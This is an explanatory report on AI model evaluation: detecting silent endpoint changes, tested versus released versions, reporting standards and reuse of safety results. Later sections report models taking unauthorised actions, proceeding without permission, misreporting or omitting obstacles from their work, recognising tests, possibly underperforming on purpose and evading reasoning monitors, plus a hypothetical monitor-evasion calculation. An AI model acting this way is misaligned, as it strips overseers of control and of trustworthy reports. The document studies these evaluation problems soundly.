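The method relies on *border inputs*, prompts for which two or more tokens are tied as the most likely answer. At a temperature of zero, a model is supposed to choose the most likely token every time. For most prompts, one token leads clearly, so the answer stays the same even after a small change to the weights. With a border input, tiny variations in the computation make the answer switch between the tied tokens. A small change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and the model then settles on one answer. Mathematically,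 as the temperature approaches zero, the signal available to the best possible test disappears for a prompt with one leading token and grows without limit for a prompt with a tie.

Exact ties should almost never occur in theory, but rounding makes them common enough to find. The researchers sent each endpoint up to 2,000 one-token prompts, three times each, and kept those that produced different answers. They would then sample five of these prompts 50 times each for reference, and later check each one with three new requests. If a prompt has two evenly tied answers, three requests to an unchanged model will all return the same token a quarter of the time. All five prompts will do this in about one check in 1,000 if the model is unchanged, and in every check if a change has broken all five ties.

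At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly monitoring with this method would cost about $2.20 a year, which is more than log-probability tracking costs but about a thirtieth of the cost of the next-best method that uses only the answers. In tests on altered open models, the cheaper answer-only method had an accuracy of about 0.9.

In the trial on commercial services, the researchers searched 131 endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers, and found usable border inputs at 78% of the endpoints. In an earlier part of the trial, they checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and identified eight lasting changes. A public record confirms one of them. On January 29, 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many parameters. Programs that still requested the old name received answers from the new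 model, so any published score for the old model no longer described the one they were using.

### What an alarm leaves open

In the first study, the method flagged an endpoint at Chutes where the tokens had changed but their probabilities had not. Chauvin and colleagues thought the likely cause was a superficial change in how the software converts numbers into text. This counts as one detected change, just as the substitution does. An alarm shows that something in the model, its prompt, the software or the hardware is different, but not whether the system has become more capable or less safe. The methods are also sensitive enough to detect a single step of fine-tuning, which may make no practical difference.

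The absence of an alarm doesn't show that a system is safe either. If a provider switched off a classifier that blocks instructions for making weapons, the model's response to the letter "x" would stay the same. Both methods also need an API, so neither could have monitored GPT-4o inside ChatGPT in April 2025.

Monitoring is more useful as a trigger for retesting. An evaluator who can't afford to repeat a full set of tests every week could monitor an endpoint for a few cents a year and rerun the tests when the monitor flags a change. Chauvin and colleagues suggest roughly this approach. The evaluator would still need to run the tests to find out whether the change was material.

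### Faults in serving the same version

A provider can also lower a model's quality by accident without changing its weights. Users began complaining about Anthropic's Claude models in early August 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three infrastructure faults, none of which involved a new model version.

The first fault began on August 5 and sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until a routine adjustment on August 29 increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of the people who used the programming tool Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The second fault occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, an error in the software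 that compiles code for Google's chips, sometimes removed the most likely token from consideration.

The effect on users depended on where they accessed the model. On Amazon's cloud service, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's it stayed below 0.0004%. The second and third faults did not affect these outside platforms. Two evaluators could therefore have tested the same version of Sonnet 4 in the same week through different platforms and received answers of different quality.

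Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the decline. The company said this was because the tests were noisy, Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. A benchmark can easily miss a fault like this. On a 500-question test where a model normally scores 80%, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points. If 0.8% of the questions went to the wrong server, the score could fall by at most 0.8 points, even if the model got them all wrong. If 16% were misrouted and accuracy on those questions fell by ten points, the overall score would fall by only 1.6 points. Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive tests and run them continuously on the systems that customers use.

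A second episode, in spring 2026, involved the product around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes a new round of complaints to three changes. On March 4, the company lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten delays. On March 26, it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions, which made Claude seem forgetful. On April 16, it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of answers. The line had passed several weeks of internal testing. When Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the line on April 20.

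None of these changes affected the API. A researcher who tested Opus 4.6 through the API in early April would have gotten a valid result for that version, while many Claude Code users were working with a less capable system under the same model name.

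## When the version tested is not the version released

A result can be out of date on the day a developer publishes it. Developers test their models before launch, often while training continues, so the version they release may be newer than the one whose scores appear in the system card.

### OpenAI's argument for o1 and o3-mini

OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in December 2024. The system card includes results for both a near-final checkpoint and the December release, and OpenAI argued that the checkpoint's results still applied to the released model. OpenAI (2025) made the same argument in its January 31 system card for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model.

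OpenAI ran certain tests on a checkpoint of o3-mini and all the others on the final model. It concluded that its risk recommendations from the checkpoint tests remained valid at launch, reasoning that the two versions had the same base model and differed only by "small incremental post training improvements".

The tests it didn't repeat all depended on people. External red-teamers, who try to draw harmful answers out of a model, had compared the checkpoint with o1 and GPT-4o. Two persuasion tests had used human participants. From January 4, users of an online arena had also tried to get past the checkpoint's safeguards, with an average success rate of 3.6%.

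Such tests are slow and expensive to repeat, so OpenAI's choice is understandable. But the red-teaming and the arena mostly measured whether the model would refuse, which depends heavily on post-training, and the two versions differed in post-training. Their shared base model is a good reason to expect the same knowledge of chemistry, but a weaker reason to expect the same refusals. The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users was also a change in post-training.

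OpenAI ran its tests for dangerous capabilities in o1 on an earlier checkpoint than the one it released. Some of the scores were lower than those of o1-preview, its predecessor, and the analyst Dylan Patel wrote that OpenAI had made o1 worse. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that the released o1 was better than the checkpoint, which had been worse at following instructions. Roon said he wasn't sure why the company had not communicated this better.

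In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he had drafted a long review of the card before he realised that many of its scores were for a version other than the one released. He asked OpenAI which results applied to the released model, and two days later he still had no substantive answer. His title overstates the problem, since the card also includes results for the December release. But the results that mattered most for deciding whether o1 was safe to launch came from the checkpoint.

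Mowshowitz also objected that deciding whether a model is safe requires an upper bound on its capabilities. OpenAI describes its capability results as a lower bound, because better prompts or tools might reveal more, and testing a weaker checkpoint lowers the estimate further. He suspected that o1 deserved a higher risk rating in some areas, but he had no results for the released version that could confirm this.

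### The o3 preview and the released o3

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, runs a series of puzzle benchmarks meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. In December 2024, it tested OpenAI's new o3 model on 100 unpublished puzzles from the first benchmark in the series, ARC-AGI-1, and reported the results in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). OpenAI released o3 the following April, and the foundation tested it again for *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

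| Version | Setting | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, December 2024 | 6 samples per puzzle | 75.7% |
| o3 preview, December 2024 | 1,024 samples per puzzle | 87.5% |
| Released o3, April 2025 | Low reasoning | 41% |
| Released o3, April 2025 | Medium reasoning | 53% |
| Released o3, April 2025 | High reasoning | No reliable score |

At medium reasoning, the released o3 returned answers to 93 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize marked the other seven wrong. Even if o3 had solved all seven, it would have scored 60%, almost 16 points below the preview's lower result.

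The comparison at high reasoning is unresolved because the model answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, or about 30. The model tended to return answers to the easier puzzles first, so ARC Prize kept this result off its leaderboard. Depending on the 63 missing answers, the full score could have been from 30% to 93%.

OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. It had trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles but had not trained the released version on them directly. It had also given the preview more computing power per answer than customers could get. The released version was tuned for chat and other products and could also take images as input.

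All of this changed between the two tests, so the scores can't show how much each difference contributed. ARC Prize's own runs do isolate the effect of computing. With about 170 times as much, the preview gained 12 points, and the cost per puzzle rose from $26 to $4,560. ARC Prize has twice recalculated these costs, using the prices of o1-pro and then o3-pro as stand-ins. When it published the December results, it had not tested a version without the puzzle training, so the effect of that training remained unknown.

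On the day OpenAI released o3, ARC Prize added a notice to its December article saying that the results were for a different version, which it now calls o3-preview. Anyone who read only the original headline could easily have credited the released model with a score that only o3-preview had achieved.

### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. Its launch announcement, partly reproduced in Willison's *Llama 4*, cited a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer. LMArena turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. Meta attributed the score to "an experimental chat version", which was not the version it released.

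After users raised questions, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons. The experimental version consistently gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena then tested the public weights as a separate entry, which ranked 32nd on April 12. The differences in score were small, so the rank makes the gap look larger than it was.

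LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025), and it changed its policies to prevent similar confusion. In its defence, Meta said that it experiments with many versions. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes in the company's favour that LMArena had not specifically forbidden customised models and that Meta had entered this one under the name Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. But Meta had not told readers that the score did not apply to the model they could download.

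The name was accurate and included a date, but "experimental" could mean almost anything, from an unfinished training run to a model tuned for this particular test. Style tuning is a special problem on a test like LMArena because a developer can raise the score by making answers more appealing to voters, even if the model has not become any better at mathematics or programming.

Meta had published the weights, so LMArena could test the released version and measure the gap between it and the version tested earlier. With o1, outsiders had to rely on an employee's assurance that the released version was better.

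Whether it is worse to test a stronger or a weaker version than the one released depends on the reader. A customer who chose Maverick for its LMArena score got a less popular model than the one advertised. Someone assessing dangerous capabilities would usually prefer that mistake to the one with o1, because testing a stronger version makes the risk estimate more cautious.

### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

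In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, published results for two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It ran both on the same cyber range, a simulated computer network for testing hacking ability. The earlier checkpoint succeeded in three of ten runs and the later one in six of ten.

The success rate doubled, but ten runs are very few. Fisher's exact test is a standard way to check whether a difference this large could easily arise by chance. It starts from the assumption that the two checkpoints are equally capable and counts the ways in which the successes could have fallen:

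1. There were nine successes in 20 runs. Nine successes can fall among 20 runs in 167,960 ways, all equally likely if the checkpoints have the same ability.
2. In 25,200 of these arrangements, the earlier checkpoint gets exactly three successes and the later one six.
3. In another 5,860, the earlier checkpoint does even worse and the later one even better.
4. Together these make 31,060 arrangements, or 18.5% of the total. Counting equally lopsided results in favour of the earlier checkpoint doubles this to 37%.

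The two-sided p-value is therefore about 0.37, which means two equally capable checkpoints would produce a gap at least this large in more than a third of such comparisons. Since the earlier checkpoint had three successes, the later one would have needed nine out of ten to reach the conventional 0.05 threshold.

The 95% confidence intervals for the checkpoints' true success rates are also wide, running from about 7% to 65% for the earlier checkpoint and from about 26% to 88% for the later one. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need roughly 40 to 50 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

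The checkpoints may still differ in capability. If we treat every success rate as equally likely for each checkpoint before testing, the probability that the later one is better is now about 90%. That could be enough to justify more testing or extra precautions, but not to report a doubling in ability as an established result.

These calculations also assume equal test conditions. Using the same range keeps the task constant, but an AI agent's success on a long task also depends on its harness, tools and token limit. A higher token limit could raise the success rate even if the weights haven't changed. To attribute a difference to the checkpoint, an evaluator has to hold these conditions constant, and more runs can't correct for differences in them.

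### What STREAM asks developers to disclose

Item 3(i) of STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, requires developers to identify the versions they tested and to say whether each had the full set of safeguards planned for release or a reduced set.

If an evaluation did not include the released version, full credit also requires an estimate of the capability gap between the tested and released versions. McCaslin and colleagues suggest running both on a benchmark where scores still have room to improve, which amounts to a small bridge run. Alternatively, the developer can describe the main differences in training, such as how long each version trained, and their likely effects.

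The choice of benchmark can determine whether a bridge run detects a difference between versions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) includes an example. OpenAI gave o1 and o3 a virology test in which they had to pick one correct answer per question, and both scored 59%. SecureBio, which developed the test, later used its harder format, which requires models to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. The formats also used slightly different question sets. A developer comparing two checkpoints on only the easier format might wrongly conclude that they were equally capable.

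Item 3(ii) covers safeguards in more detail. The developer must say whether testers tried to get around them. For full credit, it must also describe how much effort they made, for example in hours, or explain why they didn't try. It should also disclose how far refusals affected the results, since refusals can lower a model's score even when it has the knowledge being tested.

OpenAI's card for o3-mini appeared before STREAM but did much of what item 3(i) requires. It named both versions, identified the launched one and specified which tests used the checkpoint. Its statement that later changes were small and incremental might also count as an estimate of the capability gap, because STREAM accepts a brief description in words. This is a weakness in the standard, because a developer can get full credit for a sentence that nobody outside the company can check. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge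 that STREAM grades only the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests or of the conclusions that developers draw from them.

### How published reports compare

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to OpenAI's report for o3, Anthropic's for Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three date from spring 2025, before the standard existed, and were chosen partly because they were relatively detailed. At least one report met 16 of the 23 criteria at least partly, and eight of those fully.

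Results for individual evaluations were lower and uneven. OpenAI met at least the minimum on 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one o3 test but eight of 22 for another in the same report. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind's was five of 19. None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria. Reed and colleagues single out three gaps: missing example questions, incomplete accounts of how testers elicited the models' abilities, and no statement of which results would have changed the conclusions. They do not list unidentified versions among these gaps.

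The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, recorded a more specific point in its index. For chemical and biological risks, it noted that four of eight companies had run their final round of safety evaluations on the version they released:

| Company and model | Final safety tests on the released version |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Yes |
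| xAI, Grok 4 | Yes |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not recorded |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Not recorded |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Not recorded |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen3-Max | Not recorded |

The blank entries don't show that the other four companies tested different versions. For DeepSeek and Alibaba, the institute found no mention of chemical or biological testing. A "yes" covers only the final round, so a company could still have carried over earlier red-teaming, as OpenAI did for o3-mini.

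*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a common reporting format. The project has collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. Sources often use different names for the same system, such as gpt-4, gpt-4-0613 and OpenAI GPT-4, so the project's software matches these names to stable identifiers. Readers can then find results that would otherwise be scattered across separate records.

Matching an alias to a snapshot has to account for dates, because the alias gpt-4 pointed to an earlier snapshot before it pointed to gpt-4-0613. Software can't resolve the ambiguity if the original publisher left out the date.

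The project also flags results when scores from different versions or evaluators differ by more than 5%, and lists any known differences in set-up. Of the 181 groups of results with scores from more than one organisation, 94 had scores that differed by more than 5%. Such comparisons are rare, since only one party had reported results for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs.

*Evaluation Cards* applies the same 5% threshold regardless of how many questions or runs produced the scores. It would flag both a difference between 3 and 6 successes in 10 runs and a difference between 300 and 600 in 1,000, although only the second is strong evidence. Readers would also struggle to rule out differences in set-up, because 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. None of the results for AI agents included a record of the evaluation plan or its limits.

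### The time needed for testing

Roon explained the o1 card by saying that progress was now so fast that OpenAI had to write more of these cards. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge the same pressure. Developers usually prepare reports on tight commercial schedules, with several internal teams or outside evaluators working at once. If all testing had to wait for the final weights, a developer would have to delay the launch or drop the longest tests.

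Testing an early checkpoint also gives the developer a chance to fix the faults that red-teamers find, and each fix creates a new version. If every test had to use the released weights, testing would have to restart after each fix, which might discourage developers from making late safety improvements.

These are good reasons to test a checkpoint, but they don't justify presenting its scores as the released model's. Developers can name the version they tested in one sentence. Repeating the automated tests at launch takes more effort, but OpenAI did it for o3-mini. STREAM also asks developers to report how much time they allowed for interpreting results before deployment, which would help readers judge whether a late change had received serious scrutiny.

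Roon also argued that the dangerous-capability tests were meant to certify that a model was not dangerous, so they didn't need to measure exactly how good it was. This is persuasive when a checkpoint scores far below the level of concern, because a small improvement before launch won't change the decision. It is less persuasive near a threshold. OpenAI rated o3-mini a medium risk for persuasion, relying partly on the two human tests it had carried over from the checkpoint. Under its rules at the time, medium was the highest rating at which it could release a model.

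## One system card for several versions

OpenAI used evaluation results from a checkpoint of o3-mini for the model it released. Developers now apply similar reasoning to models they sell as separate products. They often cover several models in one document, or add a supplement to an older system card, instead of writing a complete card for each model.

### How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic divide their documents

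OpenAI tends to publish a full card for a main model and addenda for later models in the family and for dated updates, but it has no fixed rule. ConductAtlas, a site that archives company pages, has a copy of OpenAI's safety page from September 2026. The page lists GPT-5.2 as an update to the GPT-5 card and GPT-5.2-Codex as an addendum to the GPT-5.2 card, so anyone interested in the coding model may need all three documents. The later GPT-5.3-Codex, however, has its own card.

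A developer can publish several documents about even a small model in a month. On October 7, 2026, OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, a joint update on two models. Its *Deployment safety* page lists an addendum for an October 29 update to GPT-6 Luna alone. A reader who found a result for "GPT-6 Luna" in November had to work out whether it came from the original card or one of these updates.

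OpenAI also sometimes groups models at launch. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers the flagship Sol, the cheaper Terra and the fastest model, Luna. OpenAI treated all three as "High" capability for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for severe risks, and adapted the safeguards to each model. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, covers two models, Astra and Sol.

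Google publishes one technical report for each model family and shorter model cards for individual models. The family report suits information that the models share, such as their design, but its safety results can go out of date when Google adds a model. In May 2025, the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* noted that one of Google's newer Gemini models had done worse on safety tests than earlier ones.

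Anthropic published one card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which differ in their safeguards. Where safeguards are the only difference between two products, a developer can measure capability once, with the safeguards off, and use the result for both. It still needs separate refusal results. (Anthropic also publishes company-wide Risk Reports, which cover periods.)

The number of documents is a poor guide to how much they contain. In *GPT-5.6*, Mowshowitz called OpenAI's card for that model family a light read and complained that OpenAI's cards lack much of what Anthropic includes in its own.

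### What OpenAI tested again for GPT-6.1 Terra

OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra in October 2026 with the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated October 26. The table below compares some of the addendum's test headings with those in the October 7 update and in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A dash means the document has no separate heading for the test, although OpenAI may have reported the test under another heading.

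| Test | GPT-6 Astra card, September 3 | Sol and Luna update, October 7 | GPT-6.1 Terra addendum, October 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenging prompts, users under 18, images | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful requests to an AI agent | Yes | – | Yes |
| Jailbreaks (attempts to get past refusals) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jailbreaks over several turns | Yes | Yes | – |
| Prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
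| HealthBench | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MentalHealthBench | – | Yes | Yes |
| Respecting automated reviews and warnings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leaving a planted target alone during hard hacking problems | Yes | – | Yes |

Terra therefore had its own tests in most of these areas. It does keep the safeguards that OpenAI built for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). Both models meet the framework's higher cybersecurity threshold, "Critical". A model can meet it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or by planning and carrying out a new attack on a hardened target from only a general goal.

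The shared threshold probably explains why Terra's addendum belongs to the Astra card, even though the model closest to Terra in name is GPT-5.6 Terra. OpenAI seems to have grouped the models by the safeguards they need.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the company's overall approach to safety mitigation as "similar to previous models in this series", and the card for GPT-5.5 Instant uses almost the same sentence. This similarity is a reason to reuse a method of protection, but it doesn't imply that test results will stay the same. In both cards, that sentence also announces an important change. GPT-5.4 Thinking was OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cybersecurity capability, and GPT-5.5 Instant was the first Instant model OpenAI treated as High in both cybersecurity and biology and chemistry.

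Terra's results show why OpenAI needed new tests. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 公示 GPT-6.1 Terra 安全测试*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI ran Terra on 48,690 simulated tasks, and 22 results received a serious safety flag, 42% fewer than for GPT-6 Sol. But in a coding test with several AI agents, Terra took unauthorised actions in 11 of 80 runs, or 13.75%, compared with 1.25% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

If OpenAI also ran GPT-6.1 Sol 80 times, its rate corresponds to a single run. Under Fisher's exact test, which the previous section applied to Claude Mythos Preview, two equally well-behaved models would produce a gap this large in about one comparison in 200. The difference is probably real, at least in this simulation, though OpenAI cautioned that behaviour in simulations may not match actual use.

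### Which earlier model to compare with

When a model family has several branches, a developer has to choose which earlier model to use as the baseline. Terra received fewer serious flags than GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol. However, IT之家 reports that it had higher flag rates than the newer GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in several less serious categories, including hiding uncertainty, getting round restrictions and leaking data. An author could accurately call Terra safer or less safe, depending on the model chosen for comparison.

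The choice also affects capability results. Help Net Security reports that the error rate on OpenAI's set of error-inducing prompts, at low reasoning effort, fell from 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 16.7% for the new model. OpenAI instead described Terra as level with GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional tasks, at a tenth of the price per token. The first comparison suits customers who are upgrading, and the second suits those choosing between current models.

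Version numbers don't always identify the previous model. In the GPT-5.4 Thinking card, OpenAI used GPT-5.2 Thinking as the main baseline because there was no GPT-5.3 Thinking. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares GPT-6.2 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.1 Astra existed, but OpenAI had decided not to release it.

### The argument for carrying results over

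The case for reusing results within a model family is much the same as for o3-mini: the models share a base, later training changes little, and tests that need people are expensive to repeat. Confirming expected results also takes time that testers could spend looking for new risks.

The cost argument is weaker for automated tests. OpenAI published results for GPT-6 Sol and Luna on October 7, and for GPT-6.1 Terra 19 days later. Once a company has built the tests, it can evidently rerun many of them for each model.

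The GPT-6.1 Astra case tests the assumption that behaviour will stay much the same. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026 but shelved it after internal safety tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had been on the market since September.

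Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* gives a possible explanation. The model had improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard, but it also sometimes continued without asking permission or failed to report accurately what it had done. Training a model to persist can make it both more useful and more likely to push past a limit. A developer who looked only at the improvement might have expected the alignment results to carry over.

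In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests. Carrying those results over would have reflected well on GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI needed new tests to discover that the newer model fell short of its standard. However, neither Rai nor Mint gives scores or explains how much training separated the two Astra models. The case shows that a shared family name and a small change in the version number aren't enough to justify carrying results over. It is weaker evidence against carrying them over when a developer has shown that the differences between versions are small.

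GPT-6 Astra's record also depended on the test. Before its release, the UK's AI Security Institute ran simulations, without OpenAI's standard safeguards, in which the model could attack the software supply chain of targets it had no permission to touch. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, although GPT-5.5 was given fewer tests, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. A model can become safer at handling harmful requests while becoming more likely to exceed its instructions as an agent, so a developer can't use one result to justify carrying over the other.

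### What changed in GPT-6.2

OpenAI's next Astra release, GPT-6.2 Astra, provides some evidence on the other side. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes passages of the card in which OpenAI reported that the new Astra and Sol performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. For those tests, carrying over GPT-6 Astra's results would have been roughly accurate.

The average alignment result would not have revealed several exceptions. Both models were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports to users. OpenAI also found that both had become easier to jailbreak, and it adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. In some tests, it was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

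The two models in the GPT-6.2 card also received different risk ratings. Both meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biology and chemistry, but only Astra meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement. Their self-improvement ratings differ even though the models are close on some general measures, such as the programming test FrontierCode 2.0, where OpenAI reports that Sol scores within half a point of Astra.

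Outside evaluators disagreed with OpenAI and with each other about how much biological capability had changed since GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's tests showed little change, Sequitur Research found large improvements, and SecureBio found both gains and losses. Mowshowitz suspects that Astra recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed, but the evaluators may instead have measured different skills. If Mowshowitz is right, even a full rerun can mislead, because two versions with the same score may have hidden different amounts of ability.

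Anthropic also gave different risk ratings to two models with similar names, "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low" for Opus 5.5. If it had reused the Opus 5 rating for Opus 5.5, readers would have seen no change. The higher rating doesn't by itself show that Opus 5.5 behaves worse, because a developer can also raise a rating when a model is more capable or when assessors are less certain.

### Reusing the test without reusing the answer

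Reynolds takes a position between full retesting and carry-over. He would let evaluators reuse task definitions and scoring rules from one version to the next, but he would require new evidence for claims about outputs when the tested build changes materially. Good tasks and scoring rules take a lot of work to develop and remain useful after a model update, but earlier outputs show only how the earlier build behaved.

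He borrows an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman to explain why more data may not help. Suppose every emerald examined so far is green. This fits both the claim that all emeralds are green and the odd claim that all emeralds are "grue", meaning green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Observations made before that date can't distinguish between the two claims.

A model update is an almost literal case of this example. A thousand refusals before the update are equally consistent with the claim that the model family refuses a certain request and the claim that it refused only until the update. Running the old version another thousand times won't show which is true. An evaluator needs either results from the new version or a good reason to think the update didn't affect refusals.

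Reynolds accepts such reasons, including background knowledge about which differences matter. He also warns that shared training can make results depend on each other. If five models from one pre-training run all pass a test, their passes are weaker evidence about a sixth than passes from five unrelated models would be, because the five may share a blind spot.

His argument also applies to reused safeguards. Reynolds describes an author who combines two sound studies into a false conclusion. One study shows that higher-scoring AI systems write fewer defective legal drafts, and the other shows that lawyers catch 90% of defects on average. But the better systems might mostly fail by omitting an important case, which is hard to spot, while the weaker ones invent citations that any reviewer would notice. The 90% figure would then be too optimistic for the systems that score best.

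The same thing can happen with a monitor built for an earlier model. Suppose the old model attempts a forbidden action in 2% of tasks and the monitor catches 90% of the attempts, so 0.2% of tasks end in an undetected violation. The new model makes attempts in only 1% of tasks, but it hides them better, so the monitor catches only 70% and undetected violations rise to 0.3%. A developer who multiplied the new model's attempt rate by the monitor's miss rate on the old model would predict 0.1%. This concern is more than theoretical, because GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitors in some tests. It is sensible to use Astra's safeguards for Terra, but only tests with Terra can show how well they work on it.

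Reusing the tasks can also bias the comparison. In its addendum for GPT-5.1, OpenAI said it built its Production Benchmarks around cases where its existing models weren't yet giving ideal responses, because earlier tests had become too easy. It warned that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. Comparisons between versions need a similar warning. Suppose an old and a new model each fail on 10% of prompts, independently of each other. If the developer builds a test from prompts that the old model failed, the old model scores 0% and the new one 90%, although neither is better overall. Real test sets are less extreme, but fresh prompts would give a fairer comparison.

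The developer must still decide which changes are material. Reynolds's declared retest triggers would at least make it commit to those decisions in advance. OpenAI, for example, could declare that any training meant to make a model more persistent requires new tests of whether the model stays within its authorised scope.

### Keeping results current after launch

OpenAI launched its Safety Evaluations Hub in May 2025 to deal with results that go out of date. The public page, which OpenAI promised to update periodically, reported how its models did on harmful content, jailbreaks, factual errors and conflicts between instructions from different sources. OpenAI wrote that system cards describe safety at launch, while the hub would let it share results "on an ongoing basis", as quoted by Tom's Guide.

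It is unclear whether OpenAI still updates that page. The ConductAtlas copy of OpenAI's main safety page shows that, by September 2026, it directed readers to a newer site, the Deployment Safety Hub, which is organised around dated system cards and addenda. Readers can find there what OpenAI reported when it released or updated a model. A page of continually refreshed results could also show what had happened to an older model between documents.

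Some addenda do compare results across versions. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August 15 version of GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, with the version that replaced it on October 3. OpenAI had updated the model to respond better to people in distress, and it reported 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour it wanted. Because the addendum names both versions, readers could compare results from before and after the update, which they could never do for the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI published the addendum on October 27, more than three weeks after users got the new version.

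The Terra evaluation includes a longer comparison. IT之家 reproduces safety scores for nine models, five of which appear below. The highest possible score is apparently 1.

| Model | Production chat | Synthetic agent tasks | Semi-synthetic agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.983 | 0.998 | 0.985 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.957 | 0.998 | 0.984 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.987 | 0.997 | 0.980 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.970 | 0.992 | 0.997 |
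| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.980 | 1.00 | 0.973 |

The Sol models' chat score dropped with GPT-6 and recovered with GPT-6.1, while their score on semi-synthetic agent tasks fell slightly each time. Terra scored higher than Astra in two columns and lower in the third. Readers could easily miss these patterns if each document covered only one model. But the table works as a bridge run only if OpenAI gave every model the same edition of the tests.

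OpenAI also changes system cards after publishing them. According to the change log of the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI revised the alignment section on September 9, six days after release, to identify which tests it had built after training the model. It also added a warning that not observing failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI edited the GPT-6.2 card on launch day to say that AI self-improvement might happen one day, rather than that it was coming. Anyone citing a system card therefore needs to give the edition's date as well as the model version.

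## Anthropic's Risk Reports: reporting by period

A system card describes a release. Since February 2026, Anthropic has also published Risk Reports, which assess the risk of catastrophe from all its public models, and some internal ones, as of a given date. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary set of rules for managing the most severe risks, requires a report every three to six months, whether or not the company has launched anything. Earlier versions of the policy based the need for a new assessment mainly on how much a model had improved.

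### From compute to the calendar

| Version of the policy | What prompted a new assessment | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
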